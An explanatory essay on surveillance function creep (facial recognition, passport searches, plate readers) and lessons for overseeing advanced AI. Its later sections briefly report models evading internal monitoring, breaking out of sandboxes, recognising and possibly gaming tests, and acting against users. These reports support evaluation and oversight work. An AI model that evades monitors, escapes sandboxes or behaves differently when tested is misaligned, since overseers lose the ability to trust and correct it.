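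As safeguards, the written policy requires a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and it forbids officers to act on an alert alone. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch nevertheless calls the move from crimes to administrative breaches a difference in kind. Faulty immigration records are also a new source of error, and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to past mistakes in the Home Office's digital visa records. If a record wrongly shows that somebody has lost the right to stay, officers will stop that person by mistake even if the software matches the face correctly.

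### New people on the watchlist: Delhi and Notting Hill

Delhi Police began using facial recognition in 2018 to trace missing children. By the end of 2019 they were also using it to look for more than 150,000 people with long police records and 2,000 terror suspects, according to The News Minute. They also had a file of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" drawn from protest footage, which could include people who had never been convicted or even accused of a crime.

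The police themselves gave the approval later, in an internal order of June 2022. The Home Ministry says the order covers "suspected individuals", and an officer could easily treat somebody in protest footage as one.

At the 2026 protests, police used the technology in two ways that deserve separate judgement. They screened people arriving at Jantar Mantar for criminal records, a practice the Supreme Court is now considering. After clashes on a protest march, they also said they were using footage from their AI cameras to identify people who had allegedly been violent, and would check it against criminal databases before arresting anyone. They opened ten cases for offences including rioting and assaulting public servants. Searching for someone who hit an officer is ordinary detective work, whereas screening at the gate means checking everyone who comes to a protest. Police say their database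 is for serious offences. It isn't known whether the "rabble-rousers" file still exists or whether they searched it in 2026.

In London, police have mostly defended live facial recognition as a way to find wanted people. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, they also used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. Metropolitan Police policy had allowed this since 2024, because its watchlist categories include people under court orders or public protection arrangements. No elected body had approved this wider use.

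The Home Office says its new law will allow facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. In the same announcement, it praises the Carnival operation, in which most of the people stopped were not in breach of anything. The two statements are compatible only if the rule limits when police may switch on the cameras but still lets them add other people to the list. Right to Remain reports that its observers in Manchester similarly saw police stop people over bail or licence conditions they had not broken.

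### New databases: passport photographs

People give the government a photograph to get a passport. Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* found through a freedom of information request that British police have run facial recognition on those photographs since at least 2019. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, presented such searches as a plan for catching burglars and shoplifters, but police had already run more than 300 in the first nine months of that year. They had also searched the immigration database.

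Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* reports campaigners' claim that the Home Office, which controls both databases, let police search them without telling Parliament or the public. Of the cases here, this comes closest to Koops's definition. The cameras did not change, and most of those affected had no reason to think that police might search for their faces.

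Extending police facial recognition searches to the passport and immigration databases also affects accuracy. Big Brother Watch puts these databases at about 58 million passport photographs and 92 million immigration and visa images, compared with about 20 million images in the Police National Database. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of images, searching all three at the same threshold would return about eight and a half times as many false matches as searching the police database alone. Most of the additional false matches would be to people with no police record.

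### New cameras linked in: Flock Safety

Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. American towns usually buy them to find stolen cars and suspects' vehicles. A police department can give other departments access to its cameras, so an officer in one state may be able to search thousands of cameras in other states.

With that sharing, a town's cameras could be used for purposes the town had not chosen. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched the network to help federal immigration agents. It also reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that paid for them had no say in the search.

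In 2026 several places moved to drop the technology. Haverhill, Massachusetts, cancelled its police contract and New Bedford will not renew one, according to Crow's Nest. Edgewood, Kentucky, voted unanimously to remove its four devices. Others kept the technology but restricted it. By early December the council in Scottsdale, Arizona, had voted 5–2 to regulate plate readers, according to Crow's Nest's *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (2026).

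Hong Kong's plan to connect shopping malls to the police network follows the same pattern, except that the police are adding private cameras.

### New functions: Delhi's public works cameras

In the past few years, Delhi's Public Works Department has installed about 280,000 cameras, which the city government promoted mainly as a safety measure for women. Many are now worn out. In March 2026 the department was looking for a consultant to plan replacements with AI analytics, according to The Patriot's *Delhi PWD plans AI-enabled cameras to track crime, potholes and garbage dumping* (2026).

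The minister in charge of public works ordered the plan, and officials put it out to tender. The software is to detect potholes, rubbish dumping, dust and mob lynching, and the plan also includes facial recognition and number-plate reading. The department and Delhi Police are to have at least three live streams between them, running day and night, and are to survey sites for new cameras together.

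Delhi's proposed camera network would be about eleven times the size of the one Delhi Police already run. It would also change who is responsible, because the city's elected government would pay for the cameras, but the police who watch them answer to the national Home Ministry. Voters who want quicker road repairs can't easily reject the facial recognition, because one contract covers both. The department could buy the road software separately, since finding potholes doesn't require facial recognition.

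Some cameras are installed with a function before anybody plans to use it, as with the British council cameras that can recognise faces but don't. Liberty Investigates' *Police across UK equipped with live facial recognition bodycams* found the same thing in police body-worn cameras. Leicestershire Police, South Wales Police and the British Transport Police said they had never used the live facial recognition built into theirs. The Home Office called buying and using such devices "operational matters for police", which leaves forces to decide whether to switch the function on. In Texas, Ector County's commissioners voted to accept a $10,000 corporate gift to pay for AI facial recognition, so they did not have to decide whether to spend the county's own money on it.

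### When is a new use legitimate?

Police and ministers can reasonably answer that public needs change and that nobody who approves a camera can foresee every good use for it. If a camera was approved only for dealing with robbery, it would be unreasonable not to use it to find a missing person with dementia. Governments also win elections on promises to enforce immigration law or protect women, and when they use cameras the public has already paid for to keep those promises, they can say they are doing what voters asked.

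This argument justifies some of the cases above. Pothole detection is harmless if it runs without the face matching. Identifying violent marchers from footage is close to what people expect CCTV to be for. The Carnival operation is harder to judge. Sex offenders on the register already have legal duties towards the police, and about one stop in 12 uncovered a breach. But the rest of those stopped were complying, and everyone else who passed the cameras had their face scanned so that police could check on registered offenders.

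The argument is weaker for the other cases, because a public need for one thing doesn't show public agreement to another. Voters who want the government to deport foreign criminals have not necessarily agreed to face scans in Piccadilly Gardens to find people with paperwork problems. The Home Office published each version of its immigration policy, so the change wasn't secret. But it introduced a different kind of use through a numbered revision to a technical document, and the sign for the shoppers whose faces it scanned still described the previous purpose.

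As a remedy, Koops suggests, in Kornweitz's summary, that those responsible for a system regularly assess what it is doing. If its use has shifted, they should justify the change in terms of the system's purpose and, where necessary, take measures to make it more acceptable. This allows good adaptations. But a police force can write a persuasive justification for almost any change, so someone else has to be able to reject it.

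### Which limits work?

Governments have tried five kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it blocks best | The usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | New purposes and new groups on watchlists | Whoever wrote the list rewrites it |
| Expiry date | Any use, once the date arrives | An extension, or a new policy without a date |
| Separate databases | Searches of photographs collected for something else | Permission to search the other database |
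| Access logs | Personal misuse by staff | Nobody reads them, or the force itself ordered the use |
| Fresh approval | All five routes, if the rule defines a change broadly | Officials decide that the change isn't new |

Closed lists have worked when a legislature wrote them and police could not change them. By contrast, the Home Office's list for Holyhead lasted about three months. Germany's motorway toll system photographs lorries and reads their plates, and the toll law forbids any use of the data except for tolls. That rule came under heavy pressure when a lorry driver spent several years shooting at other lorries from his cab. Police could not use the toll data, so they set up their own plate readers along the motorways and caught him in 2013. The limit held, but it slowed the investigation into a man who had seriously injured somebody.

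A closed list of permitted uses can also fail to restrict police and intelligence agencies. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", but Kornweitz points out that broad security mandates let these agencies override this requirement. Some legal scholars want to build the limits into the software, so that it pauses when a search doesn't fit the purpose and waits for a person to clear it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can hurt people too, for instance those who need the system to issue them documents. Delaying a street search would rarely cause such harm, though it could if the search were for a missing child. No police force is known to have tested such a design on its cameras.

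Expiry dates have a mixed record. France's expiry date forced the government to go back to Parliament, which tried to extend the experiment despite poor results for some functions. Flock contracts serve as unintended expiry dates because a city can let one lapse, as New Bedford did. An expiry date seems to help most when continuing costs money and somebody has to ask for it.

Keeping databases separate slows police searches but doesn't prevent them. At the 2023 rate, police ran about 400 searches of passport photographs a year, compared with 85,000 searches of the Police National Database in 2022. The extra step needed to search a separate database may explain some of this difference, but police also had less reason to look for suspects among passport holders. If a future system searches all the databases at once, the difference could disappear. In a Brunel University response to the Home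 Office consultation, Gikay (2026) proposes stricter levels of authorisation for riskier searches of non-police databases, which would keep an extra step after the technical barrier is gone.

There is good evidence that access logs help find misuse, but not that they prevent it. In Illinois, prosecutors have charged a former deputy who allegedly searched for his ex-partner's plate on Flock more than 400 times. Another former deputy, in Florida, allegedly ran over 100 searches on his wife. The logs made such cases possible to investigate, but the searches had continued for some time before anyone acted. Prosecutors also dropped charges that had been brought against a Florida deputy over 381 unauthorised searches, so a clear record doesn't guarantee a conviction. Logs would work better if an outsider read them routinely. In Akron, Ohio, an independent police auditor is reviewing the Flock programme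 and has asked for its records.

Logs do little to prevent uses that the force itself wants. Immigration officers in Manchester could record every search perfectly even if nobody outside the Home Office had approved the purpose of those searches.

Fresh approval by elected representatives or voters has the most direct evidence of stopping a use, because some have refused it. The clearest example is the American local governments that turned against Flock in 2026, though others may have renewed their contracts without attracting attention. Nobody appears to have compared towns that require a vote on new uses with similar towns that don't. Approval inside the organisation has a much poorer record, since the Home Office's procedures did not prevent any of the changes between Holyhead and Manchester.

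After a vote to stop using a system, somebody also needs to check that it has stopped. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, officials had the Flock cameras covered with bags, but police later disclosed that the cameras were still picking up number-plate information.

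## What can overseers of more capable AI systems learn from this?

Camera analytics do a few narrow tasks, while general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program, interpret pictures and carry out long jobs with little supervision. The developers of these models have recently begun letting outsiders examine parts of their work, and these outsiders face some of the same problems as the people who oversee cameras. At least four lessons from camera oversight look useful, although none carries over completely.

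### Approving upgrades

In North Tyneside, housing blocks got live face matching when worn-out cameras were replaced, and the council doesn't say in its published replies who approved that function. General-purpose AI changes in a similar way when a developer puts a new model behind a product people already use.

Some developers tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the company's new model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. A council could similarly require fresh approval for any upgrade that lets a camera identify people, whatever the upgrade costs.

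But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results, much as an English council assesses its own cameras. An outside reviewer may read the same evidence differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

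A check at release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it. METR tried another approach in early 2026, assessing the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The equivalent for cameras would be a regular inspection of the whole network, which could reveal that somebody had loaded a watchlist in Preston.

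An inspector can read a camera's functions from its settings menu, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do. OpenAI first thought Astra might reach the critical level and needed more tests to be confident that it had. A rule requiring a vote on each new function works for face matching but would miss abilities nobody had looked for.

### The right to publish

The National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings of bias in March 2024, and the public learned of them 21 months later. If the laboratory had been free to publish and had done so, defence lawyers could have started asking about the software much sooner.

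AI developers have moved towards letting evaluators publish without the developer's approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers under older terms. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those results.

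A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce sets out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can still tell the public |
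|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts as of November 2025 | Any publication it does not approve in writing | Whatever the company approves |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | The whole review or any part of it | That the veto existed and that Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's high-access work at Anthropic, November 2026 | Non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
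| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | What access it asked for and didn't get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; also what employees say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

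Anthropic used its right to redact in the first such assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check those conclusions, but unlike the British public in 2024, who didn't know there was anything to ask for, they know that evidence is missing.

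OpenAI's restriction on internal models could matter more. The policing equivalent would be letting a tester report on the street cameras but not on the database searches, which the public never sees. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than the police had. Details of a model's training or security could help an attacker, whereas publishing the fact that software misidentifies Black women more often does not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days, rather than 21 months,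 before they publish.

The right to publish is also less useful without access. NPL could test face-matching software by running photographs through it, without attending the supplier's meetings, but an AI evaluator may need to know what happened during training and what worried employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable.

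NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. The Information Commissioner's audit of two Welsh forces had a similar weakness, because the regulator agreed the audit's scope with the forces.

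Payment seems to matter less than control over the results. The Home Office and Essex Police paid for the studies that found bias in their own systems. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and Transluce isn't taking any for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company's invitation. The Information Commissioner can make a police force submit to an audit, while METR has no such power over Anthropic.

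### What average scores hide

In NPL's test of Corsight's software, which Essex Police uses, the average rate of false alerts was low, but one woman set off a false alert about half the times she passed the camera.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in general-purpose models. The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%, and the lowest was 80.5%.

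A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions. Like the woman in the Corsight test, somebody whose work depends on one of those questions will see far more errors than the average suggests.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model can count people in a crowd, so anyone planning to have one search street footage should test it on their own cameras.

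The researchers kept an original question in the benchmark only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong, so the results probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Face-matching tests can be more representative because a city can recruit volunteers by age, sex and ethnicity and estimate the error rate for each group, whereas there is no census of what people ask AI models to do. Safety scores depend just as much on the choice of questions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built.

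### Measuring the reviewers

Nobody appears to have published how often the police's trained operators pick the wrong face. AI researchers also use human judgement as a safeguard, and sometimes as the standard for grading a model's answers, so they need to know how often that judgement is wrong.

Kelly and colleagues measured human accuracy by having four people independently answer each of the original questions, without calculators or the internet. The researchers kept only the 136 questions that at least three of the four people answered correctly. Even on those, participants were wrong about once in every 11 questions (90.8% accuracy), and the researchers attributed all 50 wrong answers to human error, not to unclear wording. The top models made fewer mistakes on a single try, but the researchers didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people or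 models are more consistent.

People are even less reliable when a task needs judgement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on exam marking. In one study, 28 markers using the same guide barely agreed with one another and were inconsistent when they re-marked their own work. In a British medical exam, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The paper concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validating.

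Automated reviewers need checking too. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to mark the answers and another to recheck those marked wrong, and the second model considered about 3% of them possibly correct. Because it rechecked only answers marked wrong, it couldn't catch wrong answers that the first model had accepted. Police similarly can't see how many wanted people live facial recognition misses.

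Reviewers of advanced AI are harder to test than reviewers of face matches. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a trainer can prepare an answer key, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a model's behaviour was deceptive or a mistake. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

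Evaluators can partly overcome this problem by creating test cases with known answers, as police do when they send volunteers past a camera. METR has done this with the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Its October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring.

### When a system can recognise a test

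A face-matching algorithm gives the same pair of images the same score in a laboratory and on Oxford Street. Rain, crowds or a bad camera angle can worsen its results outdoors, but a tester can reproduce those conditions. A supplier could tune its product to do well in a known test, but the software doesn't behave differently when a tester is present.

Advanced AI models might suspect that they are being tested. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Anthropic's new model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well when its reasoning mentions a possible test may behave just as well otherwise, but overseers can't establish that from the test result alone.

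METR (2026) had already raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened the company's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

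A good laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence about an advanced model than about a face-matching algorithm, even if the laboratory copies real conditions perfectly. Evaluators also need records of what models did when nobody was testing them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that includes looking for attempts at subversion while OpenAI's staff use the models for their own work, and Transluce can read the reasoning that models write before they answer. That reasoning helps when a model writes that it may be in a test, but evaluators can't assume that a model with that suspicion will always write it down.

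### General-purpose models and surveillance data

A vision-language model can already search recorded footage for whatever a user describes, so developers' rules can affect how a police force uses its cameras. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and lists facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, and facial recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them.

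The word "real-time" leaves the same gap as in the EU's ban, because police run many searches on recorded footage. Searching for a red jacket isn't biometric identification either, though OpenAI's broader rule against monitoring or profiling people without their authorisation might cover some of these searches.

Companies can also rewrite their rules. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

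In early 2026 Anthropic's rules led to an open dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. Software that searches CCTV recordings raises the same problem.

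Earlier the same day, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The two sides mostly disagreed about who should set the limit. Parnell's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. But if buying the records is lawful, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent the surveillance that Amodei described.

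The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in military work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published some of the wording. Under the contract, the department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" may leave room for surveillance of people who aren't the target. Delhi's police, for example, say they are looking only for people with criminal records, but their software has to scan everyone who passes. The clause also doesn't protect non-Americans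 outside the United States.

A developer can enforce its rules only where it can see or control how customers use the model. The user who asked for help planning a system to track Uyghurs was using ChatGPT, so OpenAI could ban them. Controlling a model is much harder when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. The small open model that Zhang and colleagues trained on surveillance footage runs on a single graphics card. A police force could run one like it on its own server, and the developer would have no account to suspend.
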